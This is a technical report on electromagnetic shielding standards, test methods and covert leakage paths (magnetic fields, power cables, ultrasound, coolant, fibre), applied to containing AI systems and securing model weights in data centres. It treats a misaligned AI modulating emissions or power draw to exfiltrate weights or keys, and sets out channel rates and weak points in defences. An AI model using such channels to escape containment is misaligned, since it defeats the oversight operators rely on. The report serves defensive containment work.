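Specifications for shielded rooms most often cite three documents. NSA 94-106 sets the attenuation that a secure room must provide and explains how to test it. MIL-STD-188-125 covers military communications buildings that must keep working through a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. IEEE Std 299 is a method of measurement, and Krieger Specialty Products' *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide for buyers of shielded doors, gives a title for it that begins "IEEE Standard Method for Measuring the Effectiveness". A room "tested to IEEE 299" could have almost any attenuation, so a buyer also needs to see the measured results.

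A specification has to treat each type of field separately because metal blocks low-frequency magnetic fields much less effectively than other fields. The table below lists the frequencies at which NSA 94-106 requires measurements, alongside the default minimum attenuation levels in NAVFAC's specification. A plane wave here means a radio wave from a distant source.

| Field | Frequencies tested under NSA 94-106 | NAVFAC's minimum attenuation |
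|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1, 10 and 100 kHz, 1 MHz | 20 dB at 14 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 1 MHz |
| Electric | 1, 10 and 100 kHz, 1 and 10 MHz | 100 dB from 14 kHz |
| Plane wave | 100 and 400 MHz, 1 and 10 GHz | 100 dB up to 1 GHz |

NSA's requirement also varies with frequency and type of field. In Compliance Magazine lists it as 100 dB at 10 GHz. NAVFAC's default stops at 1 GHz, below Wi-Fi frequencies, although a buyer can enter a higher limit.

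To test a room, engineers first measure how strongly a receiver picks up a transmitter with nothing between them, then measure again with the wall in between. For magnetic and electric fields, NSA 94-106 calls for the two antennas to be directly opposite each other, separated by 61 cm plus the thickness of the wall. For plane waves, the transmitter should be at least six metres from the room, if space allows, and the receiver at least 5 cm from the wall.

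The testers have to check the whole door frame, the air ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach. They also need at least one measurement for about every 17 square metres of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The lowest result counts as the attenuation of the whole room, which is sensible because a sender would also look for the weakest point.

The NSA prefers to put the transmitter inside the enclosure and the receiver outside, as in a real leak, while IEEE 299 puts the transmitter outside and the receiver inside. By reciprocity, both arrangements should give the same result for a given pair of antenna positions, but only the NSA's makes it easy to walk around the building looking for unexpected leaks.

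MIL-STD-188-125 requires inspectors to measure the finished shield with its doors, vents and filters in their normal state, and the builder to repair and retest every defect. Once the equipment is installed and running, a second set of tests checks that a simulated pulse would not stop the building from serving its purpose. The standard also aims for fewer than 20 pipe penetrations and fewer than 10 vents, to limit the number of weak points.

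Passing such a test doesn't directly show that a building keeps signals in. The building can pass even if the pulse would drive up to a tenth of an ampere through wires inside it, because the equipment can survive that. A receiver can detect currents many millions of times smaller. The Department of Defense notes that the same shield can help keep emissions in, but that its requirements cover only the nuclear pulse and other threats may need more.

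### What a certificate proves

A certificate is good evidence that the room provided at least the stated attenuation on the day of the test, at the points and frequencies tested, with the doors shut. NSA 94-106 requires tests at only four plane-wave frequencies, none of them between 1 and 10 GHz, where Wi-Fi and the clock signals of modern processors lie. A slot or a resonance could let out a signal at 2.4 or 5 GHz without affecting the results at 1 GHz. The US government may ask for extra frequencies, and a containment team should also ask for a sweep across the whole range that its hardware can produce.

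A room's certificate may be based on a test of a similar sample instead of the room itself. NSA 94-106 allows the supplier to test a sample at its own plant if it does not assemble the room on site. That test shows that the design works, but not that the buyer's crew assembled the room correctly, with every bolt tightened.

Laboratory figures for materials are even weaker evidence of how a finished enclosure will perform. The foil that SCIF designers usually choose provides more than 100 dB of attenuation between 100 MHz and about 1.5 GHz, according to its manufacturer. That figure comes from a small sample mounted on a steel test chamber, without the screws and seams of a real wall.

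### Two rooms compared

*In Compliance Magazine* compared measurements from two finished or nearly finished rooms, both tested by the IEEE 299 method. The first was a six-sided enclosure designed to NSA 94-106. The second had windows and ICD/ICS-705-style foil walls, but its owner had paid for much more than those rules require: a shielded floor and ceiling, shielded doors, power filters, and waveguides for air and plumbing.

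The second room's attenuation was at least 55 dB lower on average, and up to 80 dB lower at some points. If the first room provided about 100 dB, the second provided about 45 dB on average and 20 dB at its worst point. The magazine expected the second room's attenuation to fall further, because the builders still had to screw on the outer layer of plasterboard.

The second room met its owner's requirement, which was only 10 to 30 dB at three frequencies. But it had almost all the visible features of a high-security room, including heavy doors and honeycomb vents, so a visitor could easily have overestimated its attenuation. The comparison also supports the slot formula's main lesson, that good components add little if the joints between them leak.

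Two rooms are a small sample. The testers used slightly different frequencies in each, and the windows make it hard to tell how much of the difference came from the foil. The article also recommends hiring shielding consultants, which is good advice but also benefits the shielding industry. Owners of secure rooms have little reason to publish their failures, so nobody outside the industry can say what share of new rooms pass their first test.

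### Wear, corrosion and later changes

An enclosure's attenuation declines after construction. *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance*, a chapter of USACE's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990), lists the likely causes. Door gaskets corrode, get dirty or lose their shape, and seams corrode or crack. Filters and surge protectors break down. The chapter's typical example of a harmful alteration is a hole drilled in the shield to run a new cable.

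Spring-finger doors need the most maintenance, sliding pneumatic doors far less, and waveguide corridors the least. The chapter cites the underground North American air defence complex in Colorado, whose corridor entrances need almost no maintenance. Corridors work there partly because the rock overhead already weakens the high frequencies that they would let in.

These faults are dangerous because the room keeps working normally. Computers still run behind a corroded seam, the lights stay on when part of a filter has failed, and staff don't notice when a door has lost 40 dB of attenuation.

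Published measurements of how many decibels rooms lose per year are scarce, and the specifications give only indirect evidence. NSA 94-106 requires the supplier to guarantee that a room will keep its attenuation for at least five years with routine maintenance but without anyone retightening its bolts. USACE's 50 dB for bolted rooms suggests that engineers expected large losses over a longer period. Neither figure measures how quickly a neglected door gets worse, which must depend heavily on how often people use it and how damp or salty the air is.

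No single interval between tests is right for every enclosure. *Protection Maintenance and Surveillance* bases the interval on wear, surroundings and experience at the site, and recommends extra tests after events such as thunderstorms. The Department of Defense requires retesting of the affected area whenever someone adds a penetration or repairs a breach. NSA 94-106 covers acceptance and the warranty but sets no timetable for retesting.

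A retest can be smaller than the original survey. At the US Army's Safeguard missile-defence sites, the maintenance programme tested doors, seams and penetrations at only two frequencies, 200 kHz and 3 GHz, and compared the results with those from the acceptance tests. Some buildings have permanent coils around the outside that produce a known field, so that staff can measure any change in the field inside. This can show that the shielding has changed since the room passed, though it may not give the exact attenuation. MIRI suggests a similar check in which inspectors switch on a jammer inside the enclosure and look for leaks outside.

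Retesting once a year may be enough for a room that protects against accidental emissions, if an eavesdropper is unlikely to be listening on the day a seal fails. But a system that is trying to signal could transmit continuously and exploit any fault that appeared between tests. Monitoring the door seals all the time would be safer for containment, for example with a small test transmitter inside the room and sensors around the outside. The transmitter would need its own power supply and no connection to the computer, so that the AI could not use it to send signals.

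## What still gets out of a well-built enclosure?

A room can pass every test in NSA 94-106 and still let signals out. The specification requires much less shielding against slowly changing magnetic fields than against radio waves. According to Krieger Specialty Products, the magnetic requirement falls from 100 dB at 1 MHz to 90 dB at 100 kHz, 56 dB at 10 kHz and only 20 dB at 1 kHz, which lets out a tenth of the field. The specification requires nothing below 1 kHz and sets no limits on sound, heat or light. Every power cable needs a filter, but the filter has to let the mains current through.

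### Slow magnetic fields

Thin metal barely weakens a slowly changing magnetic field. The field drives only weak opposing currents in the metal, so the metal reflects little of it, and a millimetre of copper absorbs about 1 dB at 50 Hz.

CUORE is a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that looks for rare nuclear decays. Its signals lie between zero and a few tens of hertz, so magnetic fields from 50 Hz mains equipment are a particular problem. *The Faraday room of the CUORE Experiment* (Bucci, Carniti and colleagues, 2017) describes the shielded room built around the detector's electronics. Its panels hold 0.2 mm of a highly magnetic metallic glass between two aluminium sheets with a combined thickness of 5 mm. To test the room, the team put a transmitting coil on one side of the wall and a receiving coil on the other.

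| Frequency | CUORE room, measured | NSA 94-106, required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | just under 20 dB | nothing |
| 50 Hz | 24 to 26 dB | nothing |
| 1 kHz | 60 dB | 20 dB |
| 5 kHz | about 80 dB, the limit of the measurement | no test at this frequency |
| 10 kHz | not stated | 56 dB |

The comparison is rough, because the CUORE coils were each 5 cm from the wall and the coils in the NSA's test are much further apart. But a thin layer of the right material clearly helps at 1 kHz, and helps much less at 10 Hz.

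Thick steel helps too. Bucci and colleagues estimate that 2.5 to 3 mm of iron would absorb as much at 50 Hz as their panels, which the manufacturer rates at 23 dB. The 3.4 mm steel in NAVFAC's specification should then absorb a little under 30 dB, if it is as magnetic as the iron in their estimate.

Some nickel-iron alloys shield better because they work differently. Their high permeability draws the magnetic field into the wall, which carries it around the protected space. *Measurements of sub-nT dynamic magnetic field shielding with soft iron and mu-metal* (2020), a study of magnetic shields for particle colliders, calls this flux shunting. It works even on a constant field. *Performance of the TUCAN Magnetically Shielded Room* (Ahmed, Algohi and colleagues, 2026) explains that tiny magnetised regions in the alloy, called domains, turn to line up with the field. Once they have all turned,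 the alloy is saturated and cannot divert any more. Builders therefore nest several shells with space between them. Each shell weakens the field that reaches the next, and the reductions multiply.

The TUCAN room, at the TRIUMF laboratory in Canada, has five alloy layers and one copper layer that shields against faster-changing fields. It reduces a field that varies at 0.01 Hz by a factor of 29,500, or 89 dB, but its designers wanted a factor of 100,000. The magnet of a nearby particle accelerator partly saturates the outermost layer, and the builders added the fifth alloy layer after measurements showed that four left too little margin. The room's innermost layer is a cube 2.25 metres across, and construction took from early 2023 to August 2024.

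Other laboratories have built rooms that shield better. The reference room in Berlin, with seven alloy layers and one of aluminium, weakens magnetic fields by a factor of 75,000 at 0.01 Hz, according to *Minimizing magnetic fields for precision experiments* (2015). The room described in *A magnetic environment with reproducible spatio-temporal magnetic conditions at picotesla level* (2026) weakens them by a factor of more than 60,000 below 0.1 Hz. Its shielding factor peaks above 10 million (140 dB) at higher frequencies, where currents in its aluminium layers add to the alloy's shielding.

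Physicists built these rooms to keep fields out, and they measure the field at the centre. A server rack against the wall might get less protection than those figures suggest, especially if its own currents saturate the alloy. A single cable carrying 1,000 amperes produces a field of about 400 microtesla half a metre away, slightly more than the accelerator's field at TUCAN. Running the outgoing and return cables side by side cancels most of this field and costs far less than another layer of alloy.

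### Why slow fields carry little data

A field carries a message by changing, and only fields that change slowly get through metal, so data gets through slowly too. In *A Low-cost Through-metal Communication System for Sensors in Metallic Pipes*, Guo, Prince and colleagues (2023) built a link for sensors sealed inside pipes. They calculated that their equipment could use frequencies up to about 3.7 kHz through an aluminium wall 7 mm thick. This limit falls with the square of the thickness, so doubling the thickness would bring it below 1 kHz. Using off-the-shelf parts, including the two coils, they sent 500 bits per second over 3.4 cm, with about one bit in a hundred arriving wrong.

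MIRI cites a 2019 measurement of the magnetic field that penetrates a centimetre of copper. The field was essentially flat with frequency below 200 Hz and had vanished by 100 kHz. (MIRI credits Guo and Sun, but the dblp bibliography page *Hongzhi Guo* lists the 2019 through-metal paper under Guo and Song.) The 100 kHz result agrees with the skin-depth formula, which gives more than 400 dB of absorption at that frequency. The formula already gives about 19 dB at 200 Hz, so "flat" doesn't mean that the copper has no effect there.

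In published demonstrations, magnetic fields have carried data through shielding at roughly 5 to 40 bits per second, over distances of up to about 1.5 metres. MIRI considers such channels too slow to matter for its treaty and includes no defence against them. But they do matter to a containment team if the computer holds a password or an encryption key, which would take seconds to send at 40 bits per second.

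Distance is the cheapest remedy. Beyond a few coil-widths, a coil's magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so moving a receiver from 1.5 metres to 15 metres away weakens the signal a thousandfold, or by 60 dB. The CUORE wall provides the same reduction at 1 kHz but less at 10 Hz, while distance works equally well at both frequencies. For a large building, a guarded strip outside the walls would probably cost less than lining them with nickel alloy. A small computer that holds keys could have its own alloy box.

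### Power cables

The filter on a power cable is usually a low-pass filter, which passes low-frequency currents and blocks high-frequency ones. It consists of an inductor (a coil of wire) in line with the cable and a capacitor from the cable to the metal wall. The inductor's impedance, 2πfL, rises with the frequency f, while the capacitor's, 1/(2πfC), falls. The inductor therefore impedes high-frequency signals, and the capacitor diverts them to the wall.

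In a filter with an inductor of 100 microhenries and a capacitor of 10 microfarads, the inductor has an impedance of 0.03 ohms at 50 Hz and the capacitor 320 ohms, so the mains current flows almost undisturbed. At 1 MHz the impedances are 630 ohms and 0.016 ohms, and the filter in theory cuts a signal's voltage by a factor of about 40,000, or 92 dB. The two impedances are equal at about 5 kHz, and well below that frequency the filter barely reduces a signal's voltage.

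Moving that point down to 500 Hz would take an inductor and a capacitor each ten times as large. The capacitor would then draw about 7 amperes from a 230-volt supply even with the computer switched off, and the larger inductor would waste more power as heat. MIRI notes that practical filters have to pass frequencies up to at least ten times that of the mains, or they lose too much power.

Commercial filters tend to leave a wider gap. *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023) gives the industry benchmark for a mains supply as 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. NSA 94-106 requires 100 dB from 1 kHz, so a filter that meets the benchmark may still fall short of the specification, and neither covers signals below 1 kHz. Currie is a director of MPE, which makes such filters, but has no obvious reason to understate their performance.

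Filters can also fail at high frequencies. Currie warns that ordinary commercial filters, designed to suppress interference up to about 30 MHz, start to resonate well below the gigahertz frequencies that a secure room has to block. TEMPEST filters avoid this by using feedthrough capacitors, which have the cable running through the middle. The filter also has to sit in the wall itself, because otherwise a radio signal can travel around it and get back onto the cable on the far side.

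MIRI estimates how much data the gap at low frequencies could carry. If a filter passes everything up to 10 kHz, and the signal is as strong as the noise, Shannon's formula gives

C = 10,000 × log₂(1 + 1) = 10,000 bits per second

for each cable. If the signal is 20 dB above the noise, or 100 times as powerful, the result is

C = 10,000 × log₂(1 + 100) ≈ 67,000 bits per second

MIRI's unit of eight racks has 64 power cables, which together could carry between 0.6 and 4.3 megabits per second. That is more than a hundred times the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate, and enough to send its example 70-billion-weight model in one and a half to ten days.

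The signal-to-noise ratios in this estimate are assumptions. Reaching the total would also require a receiver on every cable, because signals would mix where the cables join at a distribution board. In one demonstration that MIRI cites, software on an unmodified computer sent 1 kb/s over a power line. Even so, the estimate shows that 100 dB of attenuation at radio frequencies is a poor guide to how much data a room's power cables can carry.

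As with radio, MIRI proposes jamming each cable at the frequencies that the filter passes and listening through the known noise. MIRI expects this to reduce the capacity to tens of bits per second per cable. Limiting a 10 kHz band to 30 bits per second requires noise nearly 500 times as powerful as the hidden signal (27 dB). At that rate, 64 cables could still leak about 2 kb/s in total, which is low enough for MIRI's treaty but too high to protect a key.

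Another option is to condition the power before it crosses the wall. Bucci and colleagues allow no mains supply inside the CUORE room, only regulated direct current. This keeps interference away from the detector, but direct current would also help to keep signals in. A filter for direct current need not pass 50 or 60 Hz, so it can block everything above a few hertz, and its capacitors draw no steady current. Very slow changes in the computer's power consumption would still show on the line. To hide them, the defender would need batteries to absorb the changes, or a dummy load that uses more power whenever the computer uses less.

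A generator or battery bank inside the boundary would eliminate the need for the outgoing cable. Batteries need recharging, which the defender could do while the computer was off. A generator needs fuel and air and produces exhaust, so it replaces one electrical opening with several mechanical ones that need waveguides and baffles.

Signals can also travel along conductors other than power cables. MIRI's list includes coolant pipes, rack frames, the metal walls and the cooling water, which conducts well enough to carry a signal even when it is fairly pure. A gap between the racks and the walls prevents electrical contact. The pipes and water need to be electrically connected to the enclosure wall so that signals on them drain away before leaving the enclosure.

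### Sound, vibration and coolant

Radio shielding depends on continuous metal, which also carries sound very well. *Application of adaptive OFDM bit loading for high data rate through-metal communication* (2011) reports sending about 12 megabits per second through metal by ultrasound. The equipment has to press against a clean, flat surface, usually with a layer of gel, because even a thin film of air stops most of the ultrasound.

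That weakness makes the defence simple. Racks should not touch one another or the walls, and should stand on mounts that absorb vibration. The shield can run unbroken underneath the mounts, so isolating the racks from vibration does not usually conflict with shielding them.

Shielding and vibration isolation did conflict at CUORE, where the detector's cooling vessel passes through the floor of the shielded room and is extremely sensitive to vibration. Bucci and colleagues left a gap around the vessel and accepted worse shielding at high frequencies. A flexible metal mesh could close such a gap without carrying much vibration. But when they covered a 3 by 25 cm opening elsewhere in the room with fine copper mesh, it weakened a test signal that they could still detect at every frequency they tried. Any pipe that has to join the shield without shaking it presents the same problem.

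Sound in air is easier to stop. Air and steel differ so much in acoustic impedance that each surface of a steel panel reflects nearly all the ultrasound that reaches it. MIRI puts the loss for ultrasound at about 88 dB for one panel, plus 15 to 25 dB for each right-angle bend in a duct. Losses are smaller at low audible frequencies, where a thin sheet moves as a whole and passes the sound on. At 100 Hz, a 1 mm steel panel stops only about 10 to 15 dB, by the standard estimate based on its weight. Bends also work less well because long sound waves go round corners. Silencers in the ducts and a heavy outer wall would help, and the noise of the cooling fans already masks a good deal of the sound.

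In MIRI's transparent tank, the cooling water falls through open air, which stops sound from travelling through the water and exposes any cable hidden in it. The tank should be inside the enclosure. The wall of a metal pipe also carries sound, so the pipe needs its own break, such as a plastic section.

### Heat and light

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat that has to leave the building, so someone watching the cooling plant can estimate the computer's power use, though later and less precisely than from the electricity meter. A large tank of coolant reduces short temperature swings. If 10 litres per second flow through a well-mixed tank of 10,000 litres, a swing that repeats every two minutes comes out about 50 times smaller. Swings that last for hours pass through almost unchanged, so to hide those the defender again needs to keep the computer's total power consumption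 steady. MIRI leaves heat and magnetism out of its defences because they are too slow to move much data.

Metal walls are opaque, so light can leave only through openings. A honeycomb vent that blocks radio still lets light through, because light's wavelength is about ten thousand times shorter than the width of a cell. A duct with two right-angle bends and a dark lining blocks light, and MIRI's design already uses bends of this kind.

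Optical fibre is harder to deal with because its purpose is to carry light out. Besides the permitted data, a fibre could carry extra wavelengths, or small variations in timing or polarisation that an ordinary monitor would miss. MIRI suggests that the defender convert the light to an electrical signal at the boundary and retransmit it with a new light source, so that no light from inside leaves the room. This removes stray wavelengths and polarisation, but timing variations may survive unless the equipment also stores the data and releases it on a fixed schedule. For a unit that runs a model by itself, a handful of converters at a few hundred dollars each would be enough. For training across many units, MIRI puts the cost at a few per cent of the price of the servers.

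A fibre can also pick up vibration. Commercial instruments use ordinary fibre as a microphone several kilometres long, by sending light into one end and measuring what comes back. New light sources at the boundary do not prevent this, because the instrument only needs the stretch of fibre outside. The defender has to keep that stretch away from anything the computer can shake.

### Emitters and receivers

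Each of these paths needs something inside the enclosure that software can control and something outside that can detect it. Much depends on whether the computer has only its normal parts or also a hidden transmitter. The table shows the rates that MIRI and Guo et al. report for each case.

| Path | Unmodified computer | Purpose-built device | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow magnetic fields | 5 to 40 b/s, up to 1.5 m | 500 b/s through 7 mm of aluminium | Magnetic alloy, thick steel, distance |
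| Power cables | 1 kb/s | several Mb/s | Filters, added noise, separate supply |
| Sound in air | no figure | 180 kb/s at 6 m | Walls, baffled ducts |
| Vibration in metal | no figure | 17 Mb/s through 63.5 mm of steel | Air gaps, isolation mounts |
| Sound through water | no figure | 4 Mb/s through layers of steel and water | Falling water, breaks in pipes |

An AI with no human help is limited to the second column. Hidden devices matter when the hardware's owner or a supplier may be hostile, as in MIRI's treaty, and inspectors have a fair chance of finding them. An ultrasonic transmitter, for example, has no legitimate use in a server and must be open to the air or pressed against metal to work. X-rays can also show parts that aren't in the official design. If time is short, MIRI would first deal with the paths that can carry a lot of data without a hidden device. It expects these to be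 radio emissions from ordinary components and signals on power lines.

The second column lists what researchers have achieved so far, and a more capable sender might do better. A blank entry doesn't mean there is no risk. Computers make sounds that depend on what they are computing, and in 2013 researchers recovered encryption keys by listening to these sounds.

Most of these paths also need a receiver close by. The magnetic demonstrations worked over centimetres or a metre or two, and a vibration sensor has to touch the wall or something connected to it. Farther away, the signal is lost in the noise. Guards and regular searches of the surrounding rooms are therefore part of the protection, as long as the searchers can be trusted not to plant a receiver themselves.

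Signals can still leave a well-built enclosure through its cables. Currie writes that an eavesdropper with sensitive enough equipment might read signals from a mains cable several miles away. The defender therefore has to stop the signal at the enclosure wall, because nobody can guard a power line all the way to the substation.

An ordinary device can also serve as the receiver. An electricity meter that reports to the utility, a vibration sensor on a pump or a telephone in the next room may already record something that the computer can influence. A sealed AI cannot break into such a device from inside the room, but an accomplice or another AI could, or could read the data if the device publishes it. The defender can keep networked sensors away from the walls and pipes and have the meter report only monthly totals.

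## Can an AI data centre be built and run inside shielding?

Builders could probably put an AI data centre inside shielding if water carries away most of the heat. Building the metal enclosure is easier than supplying power, removing heat and giving staff access for repairs. A large AI data centre uses as much electricity as a city, turns nearly all of it into heat and needs repairs every day, whereas a secure office needs only some power, some air and a door. A draft standard from March 2026 calls for shielded racks around the most valuable AI models, but doesn't specify how much attenuation the racks must provide.

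### Heat, power, fibres and repairs

Suppose a site has 1,000 racks that each draw 130 kilowatts, for a total of 130 megawatts. New America, a US think tank, mentions a planned AI data centre of similar size in Indonesia, at 144 megawatts, with an announced investment of $2.3 billion.

The flow of air or water that removes P watts of heat is

Q = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where Q is in cubic metres per second, ρ is the density of the air or water, c its heat capacity and ΔT the rise in its temperature. A cubic metre of air that warms by 15 °C carries away about 18 kilojoules, so the site would need 7,200 cubic metres of air per second. At a speed of 3 metres per second, that much air needs about 2,400 square metres of honeycomb vents, the area of nine tennis courts. A cubic metre of water that warms by 10 °C carries away about 42 megajoules. A flow of 3 cubic metres per second is then enough, and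 at 2 metres per second the pipes need a total cross-section of only about 1.6 square metres.

Radio wavelengths are shorter in water than in air, so a water-filled pipe 12 cm wide would let radio waves above roughly 150 MHz through the shield. The builder would have to split the flow into a bundle of much narrower tubes where it crosses the shield, and fit stronger pumps.

Electricity is easier to bring in because a cable can carry a lot of power at high voltage. The site would need about 180,000 amperes in each of its three supply conductors at 415 volts, but only about 2,300 at 33,000 volts. A few heavily filtered high-voltage cables could therefore supply the whole building through its shield, with the transformers inside. The filters would not hide slow changes in power use. Batteries could, but hiding a 10% change lasting an hour would take 13 megawatt-hours of storage, compared with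 about 0.2 for a change lasting a minute.

An office might need a handful of optical fibres, but an AI data centre needs far more. MIRI's example racks hold 72 chips each, so 1,000 racks need 144,000 fibres if every chip has one network link with a fibre in each direction. Most of these fibres connect one machine to another, so they cross the shield only if the builder puts it between the machines.

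Repairs may be the hardest part of running an AI data centre inside shielding, because staff have to open the shield to make them. Hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One failed machine can halt a training run that takes weeks. If the operator had to stop every computer before anyone opened the shield, little computing would get done, so a large shielded hall needs a lobby with two interlocked doors, one of which stays shut while the other is open.

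The operator could also leave broken machines in place. If one chip failed every hour and nobody replaced it, the site would lose about 12% of its 72,000 chips in a year. That loss might be acceptable if it allowed the operator to keep a dangerous system behind a closed door for months. The loss would be several times larger if each failure disabled a whole server, which usually holds several chips.

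### Building, room or rack

A builder can shield the whole building, each room separately, or each rack separately. The table compares these options for a data centre with 1,000 racks and one failure an hour.

| | Whole building | Rooms of 50 racks | Single racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shields | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Heat leaving each shield | 130 MW | 6.5 MW | 130 kW |
| Repairs behind each shield in a year | 8,760 | 438 | about 9 |
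| Fibres that cross a shield | links to the outside | also links between rooms | most of the 144,000 |
| Racks behind one faulty door | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |

Shielding a whole hall takes a similar amount of metal to shielding each rack separately. A hall 55 metres square and 6 metres high has a surface of about 7,400 square metres, including the floor, while a thousand ordinary racks have a combined surface of about 9,400. But the racks would need 2,000 doors if technicians have to reach both the front and the back, and each rack would need its own power filters and pipe connections. Since most leaks occur at doors and penetrations, shielding each rack creates far more places for a builder to make a mistake, although each mistake exposes less equipment.

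Rack shields are practical only with liquid cooling. To remove 130 kilowatts of heat with air, a rack would need about 2.4 square metres of vents, nearly twice the area of its front. Water could remove the same heat through a pipe 4.5 cm wide. Liquid-cooled racks often still use air to remove a small part of their heat, but that air could pass through a honeycomb panel of a few tenths of a square metre.

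A building shield also encloses the staff and whatever they carry. A phone in a technician's pocket would be inside the shield with the computers, and could pick up a signal from them and carry it out when the technician leaves. With rack shields, the technician and the phone are outside the shield except during repairs.

Builders can put shielded racks inside a shielded room. The US Army Corps of Engineers expects a bolted room to maintain 50 dB over the years. Since decibels add for independent shields, a room and a rack that each maintain 50 dB would together provide about 100 dB, but only if no cable carries a signal past both shields. An operator who relied on the combined 100 dB would also have to shut down a rack before opening it, or accept 50 dB during the repair.

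### Where the SL5 standard comes from

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for the weights of advanced AI models. They range from Security Level 1 (SL1), which stops only trivial attackers, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

Level 4 is the first level that includes protection against emanations (unintended signals from equipment). This protection has to stop only eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks" on the place where the company stores its weights. Level 5 adds more advanced measures against side channels, the physical by-products of computing, such as radio emissions or timing, that reveal what a machine is doing. It also calls for protection equivalent to the US government's requirements for its most sensitive intelligence.

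RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. Its experts agreed on most of the lower levels but not on the top two. Some thought Level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those that would greatly reduce a company's productivity, and shielding is probably one of them.

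### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set requirements for the highest of these levels. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach Level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft, therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and custom chips.

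The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and can use a state's existing spying infrastructure. The main intended user of the draft is an AI company close to automating its own research. Such a company might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, in which case it would give up less by running a network with no outside connections.

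All computers on this network must be in Red Zones, areas where staff may store or process protected information. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, with windows only where safety rules require them. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside. Thiergart and colleagues require radio-frequency shielding to keep signals in, and dedicated power conditioning so that nobody can learn from the power line what the computers are doing.

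The Red Zone design gives no attenuation figure for its walls, and ICD 705, the construction rules it adapts, sets none either. For the shielding it cites a government document, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, but that document's full title describes laboratory tests for compromising emanations, which test equipment rather than walls.

Red Zones must not contain wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Operators must remove or disable wireless hardware in computers. For containment, only removal is good enough, because software might switch a disabled radio back on.

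The strictest rules apply to Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of the network where computers have direct access to the weights. These computers must be in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a foreign state could extract secrets from the computers' emissions, and that an advanced AI might modulate them to communicate covertly. They summarise the specification as 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which overstates its requirement for low-frequency magnetic fields.

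NSA 94-106 was written for rooms, and a full rack leaves little space for a test antenna. Testers would probably have to test the rack before technicians install the equipment and connect its cables. They would then need another way to check the finished rack, such as a small permanent transmitter.

### Limits on permitted output

Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware that caps how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave over its permitted connections. The cap works even if a theft goes undetected, because the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. The draft calls for other controls if that stops being true.

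The draft doesn't specify a cap. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so stealing them uncompressed would take a year at about 250 kb/s. If a thief could compress the weights to a tenth of their size, the cap would have to be 25 kb/s for the theft to take as long. At 17 bits per token, that allows about 1,500 tokens per second for the whole enclave, and a single rack can produce far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to stay within the cap, including deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, sending only combined results, or moving the systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

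The same cap would interfere with training one model across several sites. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. Each enclave has to be in one building, and transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted storage devices. The draft mentions exchanging updates once a day this way, but calls the idea speculative. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centres in different cities that already train together over dedicated fibre. Companies now use this method to get around local limits on power, and they would have to give it up under the SL5 rule.

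The cap also affects how much shielding is needed. If an enclave may send out 25 kb/s, a radio leak of 1 kb/s adds only 4% to the rate at which a thief could take weights. For protecting weights alone, 100 dB racks may be more than necessary. However, a radio leak bypasses the staff who can record and inspect what leaves through the permitted connection, and even a slow leak can carry an encryption key.

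### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the racks should meet the full NSA 94-106 attenuation specification or a reduced one, and whether an enclave needs isolation at the level of the rack, the room or the building. They have also not settled the TEMPEST zoning of Red Zones, which would match the amount of shielding to how close an eavesdropper could get. They have yet to decide the bandwidth thresholds and how to separate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

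Companies would certify their own facilities, through their chief security officer or a site manager. The draft raises the question of whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An officer whose employer has just spent billions on chips would be under pressure to accept a room that falls slightly short of the requirements, so independent measurements would provide much more assurance than the company's own certification.

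The draft also leaves a gap in its rules for encryptors on links between sites. It requires two in series from different suppliers, each validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Jaikaran and Benson (2026) point out in *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memo for Senator Ron Wyden, that the 2001 version of this standard mentioned TEMPEST but the current one does not. An encryptor that meets the standard could therefore still leak readable signals, as the 131-B2 mixer did in 1943.

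Version 0.1 deliberately leaves out measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its developers', though later versions will probably include them. This is its most important omission for AI containment. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned AI might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. They treat it as a kind of insider threat and expect most defences against states to help against it too.

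The air gap, the shielding and the cap on output help both to protect the weights and to contain the AI. The placement of the shielded racks is less well suited to containment. Only tested and signed code may run inside a Weight Enclave, and staff may not program there interactively, which limits how software can shape the computers' emissions. When an AI designs and runs its own experiments, the code runs elsewhere in the network, in confined environments where full human review is not required and shielded racks are optional. This makes sense for a company that wants to stop spies from stealing weights, but one that also wanted to contain the AI would have at least as much reason to shield the machines that run the AI's code as to shield the Enclaves.

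### Other designs and standards

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more restricted kind of Level 5 facility that would only run already-trained models, a task called inference. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes and formally verified protocols, which are mathematically proven to behave as specified.

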